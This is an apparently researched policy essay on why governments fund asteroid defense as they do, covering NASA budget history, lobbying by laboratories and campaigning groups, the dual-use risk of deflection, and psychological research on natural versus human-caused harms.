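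One good reason to spend more on asteroids than on very large eruptions is that the money can achieve more, since nobody knows how to stop such an eruption. Governments can prepare for one by monitoring volcanoes, storing food and planning for damaged ports and power lines, but this work is split among many agencies. In the United States, the asteroid search has a single lead agency and a target against which Congress can check progress. It also gives space laboratories missions to build, which volcano monitoring does not.

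Protection against solar storms has more organised customers. The storms can disrupt satellites, radio and power grids, and in March 1989 one blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. The US government runs a forecasting centre whose warnings are useful to airlines, satellite operators and electricity companies. But the federal energy regulator ordered standards for protecting the grid itself only in 2013, 24 years after the blackout. Electricity companies have to meet those standards, which gives them a reason to resist expensive ones. Protection can therefore have organised opponents even if nobody benefits from the hazard.

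Governments often fund pandemic protection hurriedly, during an outbreak. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion to fight Ebola, months after the epidemic in West Africa had become an international emergency. In 2016 Congress took about seven months to approve $1.1 billion to fight Zika. Pandemics have killed millions within living memory, and vaccine makers profit from selling protection, so this hazard is neither forgotten nor strictly ownerless. Fading public interest may not be the main obstacle to funding between outbreaks. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, after attention to Covid-19 had declined, they again found strong support for prevention.

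Four hazards are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that deaths lead to short-lived increases in funding, while steady funding depends on an organisation having a regular use for the work. Airlines want forecasts every day and space agencies want new missions, but hardly anyone outside government regularly needs a plan for a volcanic winter.

### Is planetary defense underfunded?

A government can start late and still spend enough. One test is to compare the cost of protection with the harm it would prevent. In 2010 the National Research Council estimated that asteroid impacts kill a long-run average of 91 people a year worldwide, compared with 36,000 for earthquakes and 1.2 million for traffic accidents. Almost every year would have no impact deaths, and a very few would have an enormous number. The estimate had been above 1,000 before astronomers searched for the largest objects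 and determined that none of those they found was likely to hit Earth in the next century.

A simple cost-benefit sum multiplies three numbers:

yearly benefit = expected deaths a year × share of them prevented × value of preventing one death

Suppose planetary defense would prevent half of the 91 deaths expected each year, and that preventing each death is worth $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies now assume. The benefit would be about $455 million a year. But Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so they would account for only about four of the 91 deaths, and a government that counted only American deaths would put the benefit at about $20 million a year.

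Spending of $5.8 million in 2010 looks too low, whether we count the benefit to everybody or only to Americans. Spending of $300 million, in the range that Cassidy and Mani describe, is worthwhile if everybody counts but far too high if only Americans do. The estimate of 91 deaths a year is out of date. About half of that risk came from undiscovered objects wider than a kilometre, and astronomers have since found roughly two-thirds of those. These discoveries alone would cut the average to about 60 deaths a year and the worldwide benefit to $300 million, so a $300 million programme would roughly break even. This calculation leaves out damage to property, which would raise the benefit, and it values lives in poor countries at American rates, which many governments would not do.

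Comparing asteroids with earthquakes avoids putting a price on life. The National Research Council reports that the United States was spending well over $100 million a year on research and preparation for earthquakes, which kill an average of about 20 Americans a year over the long run.

| | US spending a year | Average American deaths a year | Spending per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, mid-2000s | over $100 million | 20 | over $5 million |
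| Asteroids, 2010 | $5.8 million | about 4 | about $1.5 million |
| Asteroids, 2019 | $157 million | about 4 | about $39 million |

By this standard, asteroid funding went from less than a third of earthquake funding to up to eight times as much. But earthquake funding also protects buildings, and the 1906 San Francisco disaster alone accounts for three-quarters of the earthquake deaths.

The delay probably did little harm. If an object of 140 metres or more hits Earth once every 11,000 to 30,000 years, the chance of such an impact during a 15-year delay is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 700. According to the National Research Council, about three-quarters of impacts would kill nobody because they would hit the ocean or empty land.

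The philosopher Joel Marks thinks this kind of reasoning gives too little weight to the worst case. In *The Worst Case*, Marks (2022) argues for much higher spending because an object ten kilometres wide could end civilisation or wipe out humanity. Astronomers might not see one until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and it could then reach Earth in less than a year. Building and testing an interceptor would take far longer, so Marks wants one ready in advance. He says only nuclear explosives could stop such an object with present technology.

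Marks quotes an opposing view from the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who wrote that society should pay more attention to "banning cigarettes, and stopping drunk driving". They were comparing probabilities, and he objects that a risk also depends on how much would be lost. But the average of 91 deaths a year already includes impacts that kill everyone alive. It leaves out the people who would never be born, as well as comets that take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, which probably account for much of the remaining danger from very large objects. The National Research Council estimated that these comets posed less than about 1 percent of the original danger, or roughly ten deaths a year at most, and judged that no proposed survey could find them all.

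If every such comet would end humanity, and a government counted 100 future people for each person alive today, those ten deaths a year would count as about 1,000. Preventing half of them would be worth $5 billion a year at the same value per life. Even then, a larger budget for finding asteroids would do little about the comets. Most of the extra money would have to go to interceptors, and Marks accepts that keeping nuclear explosives for them would itself be dangerous.

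## Who campaigns for planetary defense, and what do they gain?

NASA's spending on planetary defense rose from $5.8 million in 2010 to $157 million in 2019, although the hazard had not changed. Nobody profits from the hazard itself, but some people profit from the response, including laboratories that build spacecraft, astronomers who need telescopes, societies that raise money from space enthusiasts and, at times, the designers of nuclear weapons. In Wilson's scheme, their support moves asteroid defense closer to client politics, the kind that gives sugar growers their price supports.

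### A destination for astronauts

The case for searching for asteroids was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, when Congress set a goal for the search but did not fund it. Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, an American campaigning group, therefore looked for a political reason for the rise in spending and found one in NASA's plans for its astronauts.

In 2009 a White House review committee judged that NASA's programme to return people to the Moon was unsustainable, and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as an early destination instead. In its next budget request, NASA cancelled the Moon programme and asked for more than five times as much money for asteroid observations, describing the objects it would find as possible "destinations and resources" for explorers. The second large increase came in the request for 2014. NASA wanted a robotic spacecraft to move a small asteroid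 into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and it asked for twice as much money to search for a suitable one.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Spent ($ million) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | Nothing yet |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | NASA plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | Spending catches up with the request |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA plans to move an asteroid |
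| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress adds money for DART |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA formally proposes DART |

Dreier inferred this explanation from the timing and from the wording of NASA's requests. Another possible cause of the first rise is the National Research Council's report on the impact hazard, which also came out in early 2010 and gave examples of what NASA could do with more money. NASA cited both the report and the astronauts in the same request. Dreier thinks the report provided the scientific basis and the astronauts made the political difference, but the timing alone can't separate their effects.

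The 2014 rise is better evidence for his view. The report was three years old by then, and the Chelyabinsk explosion in February 2013 came too late to influence the rise, because the White House had already settled on $40 million.

In 2017 the White House dropped the plan to move an asteroid, which provides a rough test of how much the search for asteroids depended on astronauts. If it had depended on them entirely, its funding should have collapsed. Spending on observations fell from $43.9 million in 2017 to $35 million in 2018, but reached $59 million in 2019. Perhaps NASA had mentioned astronauts mainly because they were a good argument for funding. Or perhaps the astronauts brought in the money at first, and the people it paid then had their own reasons to defend it.

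### Work for a laboratory

Most of the growth in funding after 2016 paid for DART, the spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022. Congress funded it in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally asked for any money. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory managed the mission. In 2017 the laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own coming up, and Dreier suspects that this explains Congress's sudden interest. This is also an inference, but the laboratory did seek support for the project from legislators and NASA officials.

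NEO Surveyor, the infrared telescope that NASA needs for its search, was harder to get funded. Its designers repeatedly entered it in a NASA competition for planetary science missions, but it never won because it was meant mainly for safety and was competing against missions designed for science. It made real progress only after planetary defense got its own budget, and even then NASA proposed cutting its funding by $130 million in 2022. The National Space Society's *Prominent Space Organizations Join in Support of NASA's NEO Surveyor Asteroid-Finder* describes how the Planetary Society and another campaigning group opposed the cut in a letter to the House Appropriations Committee. The committee then provided enough money to avert what the National Space Society's policy chair called "catastrophic damage to the project".

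Both missions addressed the same hazard, but DART gave work to a laboratory that needed it at the time. DART was also cheaper, which made it easier to start regardless of who built it. In 2019, NASA planned to spend about $310 million on DART, while NEO Surveyor will cost about $1.2 billion to develop.

Dreier (2023) wrote in *The Space Advocate* that "saving humanity wasn't enough" and that planetary defense had to be useful to somebody in the short term. This account is easier to believe because Dreier works for a campaigning group yet gives campaigners rather little credit.

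### A budget that is mostly one telescope

In 2019 NASA expected to spend about $100 million on planetary defense in 2024. It spent nearly three times that, mostly on the NEO Surveyor telescope. For 2026 the White House requested $304.2 million, of which $266.3 million, or seven-eighths, was for the telescope, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*.

The other $38 million went to observations with existing telescopes, most of them on the ground. NASA spent $40.5 million on such work in 2014 and $41 million in 2024, when prices were about a third higher. Almost all of the growth in spending over that decade therefore went to spacecraft, and observers could buy less with their share in 2024 than in 2014.

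NASA planned for the total to rise to $346.3 million in 2027 and then fall to $81 million in 2028, when the telescope is due to launch. The total would fall because a finished telescope costs much less to run than to build. But in 2019 NASA had promised a continuing series of planetary defense missions, with DART first and the telescope second, and its plans to 2030 include no money to build a third.

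The companies and universities working on NEO Surveyor will then need other projects. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California manages the mission and is building the telescope. BAE Systems is building the spacecraft in Colorado, and Utah's Space Dynamics Laboratory is supplying parts of the camera. The University of California, Los Angeles, leads the scientific team. If Dreier is right about DART, these organisations and their representatives in Congress are the most likely to campaign for a third mission.

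### The fights over 2026 and 2027

In May 2025 the White House proposed to cut NASA's budget by 24 percent and its science budget by 47 percent. The proposal gave planetary defense slightly more than NASA had spent on it in 2024 but cut the rest of planetary science by more than a third.

This may not be special treatment for a programme that protects the public, since the White House also wanted to cancel OSIRIS-APEX. That spacecraft brought back samples from the asteroid Bennu under an earlier name and is now on its way to Apophis. Apophis is about 340 metres wide and will pass very close to Earth in April 2029. It will miss, but astronomers rarely get such a good look at an asteroid large enough to devastate a region.

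A simpler explanation for NEO Surveyor's continued funding is that the mission was nearly finished. The White House proposed similar cuts for 2027, and Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that would probably end. The proposal again funded NEO Surveyor, along with a probe to Saturn's moon Titan and a large space telescope, neither of which has anything to do with asteroid impacts. All three missions were close to launch and in their most expensive phase of development.

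Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026. It provided $300 million for NEO Surveyor and $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) credits a campaign that sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages and brought more than 300 people to two days of lobbying. Kiraly is the Planetary Society's director of government relations, so he has a reason to think well of the campaign.

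The effect of the messages is hard to judge, because Congress restored money across nearly all of NASA's science and at other research agencies too. Some of the legislators Kiraly thanks had local reasons to support the funding. Senator Chris Van Hollen represents Maryland, where DART's laboratory is. Judy Chu's district includes Pasadena, where the Jet Propulsion Laboratory employs thousands of people, and Dale Strong's includes the NASA centre in Alabama that oversees part of NEO Surveyor's work. But Don Bacon, who also led the effort, represents a district in Nebraska, which has no NASA centre.

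The 2027 budget is still unsettled. The White House again tried to end OSIRIS-APEX, and in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee again set aside $20 million for it, as well as at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Senate appropriators' November draft would give NASA's science programmes $7.43 billion, compared with $6 billion in the House version (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Stopgap government funding runs out on 11 December 2026. OSIRIS-APEX is still flying and is expected to reach Apophis in late spring 2029, according to University of Arizona News' *Three years into its second mission, OSIRIS-APEX sets its sights on 2029*.

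### Enthusiasts, astronomers and miners

The astronomer Carl Sagan founded the Planetary Society in 1980 with two colleagues from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The society says members and donors fund its work, which covers space exploration, the search for life, and asteroid defense. The asteroid threat helps it raise money. After Dreier's article on the 2027 budget, the society appeals to readers to donate and become a "Planetary Defender".

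Olson thought that lobbying for a widely shared interest was often a by-product of an organisation that people had joined for something else. The Planetary Society fits this quite well. Someone who joins because they love pictures of Saturn also pays for letters to Congress about asteroids. The B612 Foundation, which scientists and former astronauts founded to deal only with asteroids, shows how hard the work is without members who joined for other reasons. In 2012 it announced that it would raise about $450 million from private donors for a space telescope to find asteroids, but it raised far less.

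Astronomers gain equipment as well as salaries. NASA's asteroid budget pays the full running costs of a three-metre infrared telescope in Hawaii, which is also used for other planetary science and astrophysics. A comment article in Times Higher Education called the search for dangerous asteroids "a useful wheeze" for getting more money into studies of the solar system. But NEO Surveyor kept losing to other missions, which shows that not all astronomers wanted the money spent this way.

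Mining companies could also benefit from the search, since a catalogue of asteroids would help them choose which ones to mine. NASA lists mining among the possible uses of the objects it finds. In 2015 Congress gave American companies ownership of whatever they extract from asteroids, though the industry had nothing to sell yet. The two best-known companies, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, both had new owners by early 2019, and neither had reached an asteroid. A newer company, AstroForge, launched a probe in February 2025 and lost contact with it. Would-be miners have had little influence on asteroid budgets so far.

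Another space industry is making the search harder. According to the National Space Society, NASA has acknowledged that large groups of satellites in low orbits interfere with asteroid observations from the ground. Limiting the number or brightness of these satellites would cost their owners money, so the owners could one day become the organised opponents that the asteroid search has so far lacked.

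### Bomb designers and astronomers

In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop them. Astronomers led the study of finding them. The study of stopping them centred on a workshop in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Many participants worked on nuclear weapons or on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to shoot down missiles, partly from space. Their main opponent, the Soviet Union, had dissolved less than a month before the workshop.

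One of them was Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative. At a second workshop in 1995, he proposed that American and Russian designers work together on a nuclear explosive of about a thousand megatons, twenty times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested.

Many astronomers were uneasy about having weapons designers as allies. They expected a good search to give decades of warning of a large asteroid, which would leave time to build whatever was needed to stop it. The weapons designers were more interested in small objects, which arrive more often and with less warning, and so provide a reason to keep interceptors ready. The two groups could agree on telescopes much more easily than on bombs. Each was recommending the work it knew how to do, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

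Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, argued that the astronomers helped the weapons designers anyway. Mellor, who studies how scientists communicate, found that they had presented the impact threat, to each other and to the public, as a story of rescue by technology. Such a story needs somebody to stop the asteroid, and in the 1990s the people who offered to do so were mostly weapons designers. Mellor thought this "narrative imperative" drew astronomers into repeated meetings with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, despite their worries about weapons in space, and made those weapons seem more legitimate.

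Her evidence is stronger on what scientists wrote than on what governments funded. The United States spent around $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative in its first decade, while asteroid searches received very little, so missile defence hardly depended on the astronomers' approval. No country has stationed an asteroid interceptor in space, and DART carried no explosive. Defenders of the astronomers can also point out that a story that suits weapons designers may still be true, as it may be for the very large objects that worry Marks.

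One American decision does support Mellor. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the government was keeping surplus nuclear weapon components until senior officials had evaluated their use against asteroids. The threat of an impact had become a reason, even if only a minor one, to delay dismantling a weapon.

The laboratories are still working on the problem. In 2023 physicists at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, published a computer model of how X-rays from a nuclear explosion would heat an asteroid's surface. The heated rock would vaporise and stream away, pushing the asteroid the other way. A year later a team at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico tested the idea on pieces of quartz and glass about 12 millimetres wide. A burst of X-rays accelerated them to about 70 metres per second, and the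 team calculated that the method could deflect an asteroid up to about four kilometres wide.

The weapons laboratories use similar models and the same X-ray machine to check ageing warheads without exploding them, so asteroid research also keeps their staff in practice. Green finds in *Planetary Defense* that governments have paid more attention in recent years to using nuclear weapons to deflect asteroids, even though this conflicts with efforts to disarm and to keep weapons out of space.

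### The deflection dilemma

Sagan campaigned for asteroid research, but he also helped make the best-known argument against building a deflection system too soon. In a 1994 article, he and Ostro favoured better study of the impact hazard. They estimated that an impact by an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people, and considered the research cheap for what it would reveal. They worried much more about deflection, because a tool that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

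A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them into it. Suppose it can shift an asteroid's path by ten times Earth's radius. It could then cause a collision with any asteroid that would otherwise have passed within eleven radii of Earth's centre. Leaving gravity aside, a circle of that radius has 121 times the area of Earth's disc, so for each asteroid on course to hit Earth, there would be about 120 near misses that somebody could turn into hits.

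The natural risk is also very low, so even a small chance of misuse could exceed it. An asteroid wider than a kilometre hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have found about 95 percent of these asteroids and know of none that is a concern, so the chance of being hit by an undiscovered one is nearer 1 in 100,000 per century. If the chance of somebody deliberately steering a large asteroid into Earth were higher than that, a permanent deflection system would add more danger from such asteroids than it could remove. Nobody can measure a probability of misuse that small. Searching for asteroids also weakens the case for a deflection system, because each harmless one found lowers the natural risk and adds to the list of objects that somebody could steer towards Earth.

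The usual reply is that asteroids make poor weapons. DART's results show how slow one would be. The crash changed the speed of its target, which is about 150 metres wide, by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A push along an asteroid's orbit also changes how long each orbit takes, so the effect builds up over time:

shift in position ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

A change in speed of 2.7 millimetres per second would take about 25 years to shift a similar asteroid by one Earth radius. A nuclear explosive could push much harder, but the attacker would still have to wait for a suitable asteroid and then for it to arrive. Astronomers in other countries would probably notice the new orbit, and their governments might have time to push the asteroid away. Hitting a particular country would require far more precision than hitting the planet, and a large impact would ruin the attacker's harvests as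 well. Any state able to do all this could build nuclear missiles, which reach their targets in about half an hour.

These points make an asteroid attack a bad choice for a government that wants to win a war. They are less reassuring about a ruler or group that wants destruction for its own sake, though such people would need a large space programme and years of secrecy. Open Forum's *Planet wars* treats the dilemma as part of the larger question of whether activity in space makes war more or less likely. On that view, the danger from deflection depends a good deal on how much the major powers trust each other.

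The dilemma is a stronger argument against keeping interceptors on permanent standby, as Marks wants, than against the search or an occasional test. If astronomers can give decades of warning, governments can wait until they know of a real threat before building a powerful deflection system. They can't wait with a comet or an asteroid found late, so people who worry mostly about those have more reason to accept the risk of misuse.

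Governments could also agree in advance on who may move an asteroid and under what conditions. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, see a need for ready-to-use international agreements. Their example is 2024 YR4, an asteroid discovered in December 2024 that at first seemed to have a 1.3 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled out a collision. If they had confirmed one, even an honest attempt at deflection could have set countries against each other, because a push that was too weak might have moved the point of impact from one country to another.

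## Do people judge human-made dangers more harshly than natural ones?

If an attempt to deflect an asteroid was too weak and only moved the impact from one country to another, the damage might be no greater, but the victims would have somebody to blame. Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that people would judge the disaster more harshly for that reason. This could matter in politics, because anger can move large, scattered groups to act even when each member could leave the effort to others.

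### The same harm from different causes

In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to prevent or repair various threats to public health and the environment. They report that people offered significantly more when the threat had a human cause, "though the effect was not large". Some individual comparisons show a wider gap. In a survey cited in Baron's *Thinking About Global Warming* (2006), people offered about $19 to save Mediterranean dolphins from pollution but only $6 to save them from a new virus.

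Later researchers found the same pattern in other settings. In a field experiment in the Netherlands, Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2005, *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems*) found that people were also willing to pay significantly more to correct a problem that humans had caused. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014, *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*) report four experiments in which participants judged the same loss, such as a given number of dead birds, to be worse if people had caused it.

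Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, studied personal misfortunes rather than the environment. They gave 185 people, mostly undergraduates, ten pairs of equally severe events, one with a natural cause and one with an artificial cause, and asked which they would prefer if one had to happen. A second group of 91 people said which event in each pair outraged them more. The table shows five of the pairs and leaves out people who chose neither event.

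| Misfortune | Natural or artificial cause | Preferred natural | Preferred artificial | More outrage at natural | More outrage at artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation of a town | Volcano or power plant accident | 115 | 9 | 2 | 74 |
| Broken leg | Hiking or car accident | 125 | 30 | 8 | 63 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning or power line | 86 | 28 | 16 | 55 |
| Food poisoning | Organic restaurant or fast food | 79 | 37 | 48 | 18 |
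| Lung cancer | Genes or smoking | 81 | 44 | 53 | 26 |

In each of the ten pairs, more people preferred the natural version than the human-made one. Across all ten, 97 of the 185 participants leaned significantly towards natural causes, and none leaned significantly towards human ones.

The pairs often differed in more than naturalness. One compared a dog bite with a stabbing, which is deliberate. Participants may also have imagined worse injuries from a car accident than from a hike, even when told the injuries were equal. Their preference for lightning over a downed power line is harder to explain this way, because they found lightning scarier, by 127 to 27.

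### Why the cause matters to people

Many people think well of nature. In *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 301 adults in five American states prone to natural disasters. Most of the statements they tested were comparisons, such as that natural things are generally safer than artificial ones. Participants believed substantially in nature's goodness, and those who had lived through a natural disaster believed in it no less than the others.

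In *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, Siegrist and Berthold (2024) looked for a similar belief among 531 Germans. They wrote 14 statements based on Romantic art and literature, including "What comes from nature cannot be bad in principle". People who agreed more strongly with the statements also saw greater risk in human-made hazards, with a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. For hazards such as lightning and swimming accidents, it was only 0.23. But all four human-made hazards were things like pesticides and artificial sweeteners, so the result may be mostly about food.

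When Siegrist and Sütterlin gave participants identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, participants still judged nuclear power more negatively. Their existing feelings about each technology affected how they read the information. Love of nature can't explain why people fear some technologies more than others, since a solar panel is no more natural than a reactor. Feelings also accounted for the harsher judgments of human-caused losses. Once the researchers allowed for how bad an event made people feel, its cause made no further difference.

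Outrage is one such feeling, and the food poisoning result suggests that it depends on more than whether a cause is artificial. More people were outraged by the organic restaurant than by the fast-food one, perhaps because customers expect an organic restaurant to take more care. With lung cancer, 86 of 89 people thought the smoker was more responsible for the illness, so genetic cancer may have seemed more unjust. But people still preferred the natural version of both misfortunes, so outrage doesn't fully explain their preferences.

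People may also pay more because they feel responsible themselves. Baron asked 76 people what share of their economies rich countries should give up to prevent or offset damage from global warming. When the victims were poor countries, the average answer was 4.5 percent whether the warming was natural or caused by other rich countries, and 5.6 percent if the participant's own country was among those responsible. This looks more like guilt than anger at wrongdoers. But Bulte and colleagues found evidence for an "outrage effect" and none that moral responsibility mattered, so the question remains open. The answer matters politically because an angry public may demand limits on a company, while a guilty one may be content to pay for repairs.

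*Public Responses to Technological Risks* (Freudenburg and Pastor, 1992) reviews research showing that people object less to risks they choose, such as smoking, than to similar risks that others impose on them. People also worry more about unfamiliar technologies and those that could cause a dreadful accident. According to *The Perception of Lethal Risks* (Schubert and Brück, 2014), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that these characteristics explained only about 20 percent of the variation in perceived risk, and that asking whether a risk seemed unnatural or immoral improved the prediction.

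An asteroid impact is dreadful and nobody consents to it, but nobody imposes the danger on others and keeps the benefit either. Freudenburg and Pastor see that arrangement as the usual source of conflict over technology. Farmers who learn that a company will build a toxic waste incinerator nearby can protest or put up with it, but they can't take their business elsewhere.

The sociologist William Freudenburg thought many such conflicts were really about trust. He used the word "recreancy" for institutions' failure to do their jobs with enough vigour to justify the trust people place in them. In *Risk, responsibility and recreancy* (2001), he links this to specialisation. People live longer than they did a century ago partly because specialists look after their water, medicines and electricity, but they also depend more on strangers whose work they cannot check.

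In *Risk and Recreancy* (1993), Freudenburg tested the idea with survey data on nuclear waste facilities. Recreancy explained roughly three times as much of the variation in people's concern as their social background and ideology combined. But the survey can't show whether distrust of a site's managers leads people to fear the waste, or fear of the waste leads them to distrust anyone who wants to bring it to their area.

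Recreancy, the failure of institutions to do the job they were trusted with, could turn a natural disaster into a scandal as well. If an undiscovered asteroid destroyed a city, people would probably ask why Congress had been so slow to pay for the search for asteroids.

### Is the harsher judgment a bias?

Siegrist and Sütterlin call it a bias to judge harm more harshly when people cause it than when nature does. A bird's death is the same loss whether an oil spill or a storm causes it, and a government that spends more to prevent deaths from spills than deaths from storms will save fewer birds for its money. They worry that people who feel differently about the two kinds of death will reject cost-benefit analysis, which counts them equally.

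The usual argument for treating human-made and natural dangers differently is deterrence. If an oil company has to pay for a spill, it and its competitors have a reason to prevent the next one, whereas a penalty can't prevent a storm. Suppose a spill and a storm each kill 1,000 birds. If punishing the company would prevent a second spill of the same size, it would save 1,000 birds that no response to the storm could save. People who get angrier about the spill may be following a rule that works well in ordinary life.

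Deterrence doesn't justify all the answers people give. In an experiment by Baron and Ilana Ritov, participants wanted higher compensation for infertility caused by a drug than for infertility caused by a natural disease, even when the amount had no effect on what the drug maker paid and so could not deter anyone. The dolphin survey is less clear. The respondents would have paid rather than the polluters, so their money would not have deterred polluters, but some respondents may have thought pollution was easier to stop than a virus.

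These comparisons also mix up whether people caused a hazard with whether anyone benefits from it, since polluters usually save money by polluting and nobody profits from a virus. Another of Baron's experiments comes closer to separating the two, because both hazards were human-made. Participants would rather have companies clean up their own waste, even if it threatened nobody, than spend the same money on much more dangerous waste from a company that no longer existed. If voters feel the same way, it will be hard to fund the cleanup of sites like the Valley of the Drums ahead of less dangerous sites whose owners are still in business. Blame directs attention to hazards that somebody owns, so a hazard without an owner can be neglected even if people created it.

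Experts have sometimes been too quick to call the public irrational. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that a nuclear power plant was less likely to kill the average citizen than a falling meteorite was. Many risk analysts took this as evidence that fear of nuclear power had little to do with the real danger. Freudenburg and Pastor point out that the commission later withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. They also cite a later comparison with operating experience, in which every value fell outside the study's 90 percent confidence range. This doesn't prove that the public judged the risk correctly, but it does give people a reason to distrust very precise reassurances.

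### From dead birds to catastrophes

Most of these experiments concern harms that are small, easy to picture and certain to have happened. Catastrophic risks are uncertain and have few or no precedents, so researchers can't assume that the results hold at that scale.

People's reactions barely grow with the size of the harm. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) describe research in which 899 adults eligible for jury service judged invented cases about companies whose products had injured someone. Participants found a company's behaviour equally outrageous whether the harm was mild or severe, although they wanted to punish severe harm more. Kahneman and his colleagues also argue that the sums people offer for environmental causes in surveys express how they feel about a typical example, with little regard for how many animals or lakes are at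 stake. A 1993 study that reached a similar conclusion was funded by the oil company Chevron, and companies that might have to pay for a spill have reason to welcome doubts about such surveys.

If outrage depends on conduct rather than consequences, a near miss at a laboratory could make people as angry as a real outbreak, provided they heard about it. That anger would help a government act before a disaster. But people might be no angrier about a technology that endangered billions than about one that endangered a few dozen.

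In one part of *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 257 British participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that killed 80 percent of humanity and one that killed everyone. As expected, 83 percent ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 percent dying or from 80 percent dying to everyone dying. Across samples totalling 2,507 people, the paper reports that participants wanted to prevent extinction but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors who could recover. Some philosophers think the second step is far worse, because it also removes all future generations.

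### Wide support and local anger

Polls show a good deal of support for protection from asteroids. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 US adults. Sixty percent said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and another 30 percent called it important but less urgent. Only 12 percent gave top priority to sending astronauts to the Moon, and 11 percent to Mars. Support for asteroid monitoring had hardly changed since 2018, when 62 percent called it a top priority.

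NASA divides its budget quite differently, spending billions of dollars a year on returning astronauts to the Moon and about $300 million on planetary defense. Some of this gap reflects the price of rockets, and Pew did not ask people to trade one goal against another. The respondents were also not following the subject closely, since a third had heard nothing at all about NASA in the previous year. Many people support asteroid monitoring but do little to press for it, as is true of voters and disaster prevention in general.

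In the same survey, about 70 percent of Democrats called monitoring the Earth's climate a top priority for NASA, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. For asteroids, the figures were 64 and 57 percent. NASA would only take measurements in both cases, but climate measurements affect the case for limits that would cost fuel companies and their customers money. The parties' long quarrel over climate policy probably explains much of the gap. Even so, the gap shows that a human cause doesn't guarantee a united and angry public, because people first have to agree that the danger exists and that somebody is to blame.

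People who live beside the danger agree more easily. Freudenburg and Pastor found that conflicts over hazardous sites often draw in homeowners who have never protested before and who worry about their families' health and the value of their houses. Even then, some people leave the work to others, and researchers found plenty of this free-riding among opponents of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The minority who do the work tend to believe that "if I don't do it, nobody else will".

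Contact with officials can make these people angrier. Freudenburg and Pastor cite 19 cases of toxic contamination that residents, not officials, first pointed out. In 18 of them, the residents judged the official response inadequate. Neighbours like these have helped to stop nuclear plants and, more recently, data centers. They are the kind of small group with a lot to lose that Olson expected to organise, unlike the scattered potential victims of a laboratory accident or an AI system that threatened the whole world.

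Public anger also rises and falls. Freudenburg and Pastor describe a cycle that includes Peltzman's point that industries do better once voters stop watching. When the public trusts a regulator, enforcement gradually weakens, which makes an accident more likely. After an accident, critics gain credibility and the regulator has to become stricter, or at least look stricter, until trust returns. In this account, public anger can temporarily offset an industry's advantage.

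Regulators and companies can also try to recover trust by discrediting their critics. Officials can dismiss complaints that seem ignorant, emotional or selfish, so they have a reason to describe opponents that way. Freudenburg and Pastor accept that some opponents are ill-informed, but the case studies they review mostly found angry, rational people who had led fairly conservative lives and often worked with their own scientists.

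## How did nuclear power's promoters shape its regulation?

People who fought nuclear plants near their homes in the 1970s faced an industry that the federal government had spent twenty years building up. American nuclear power began with officials who wanted an industry and had to persuade companies to join it, whereas Stigler expected industries to seek regulation for their own benefit.

### An agency with conflicting duties

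Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies and told the AEC to encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) traces the hurry to develop commercial nuclear power mostly to the Cold War. The country had no immediate need for the electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build useful reactors first, and they wanted to show that atomic energy could do more than destroy cities.

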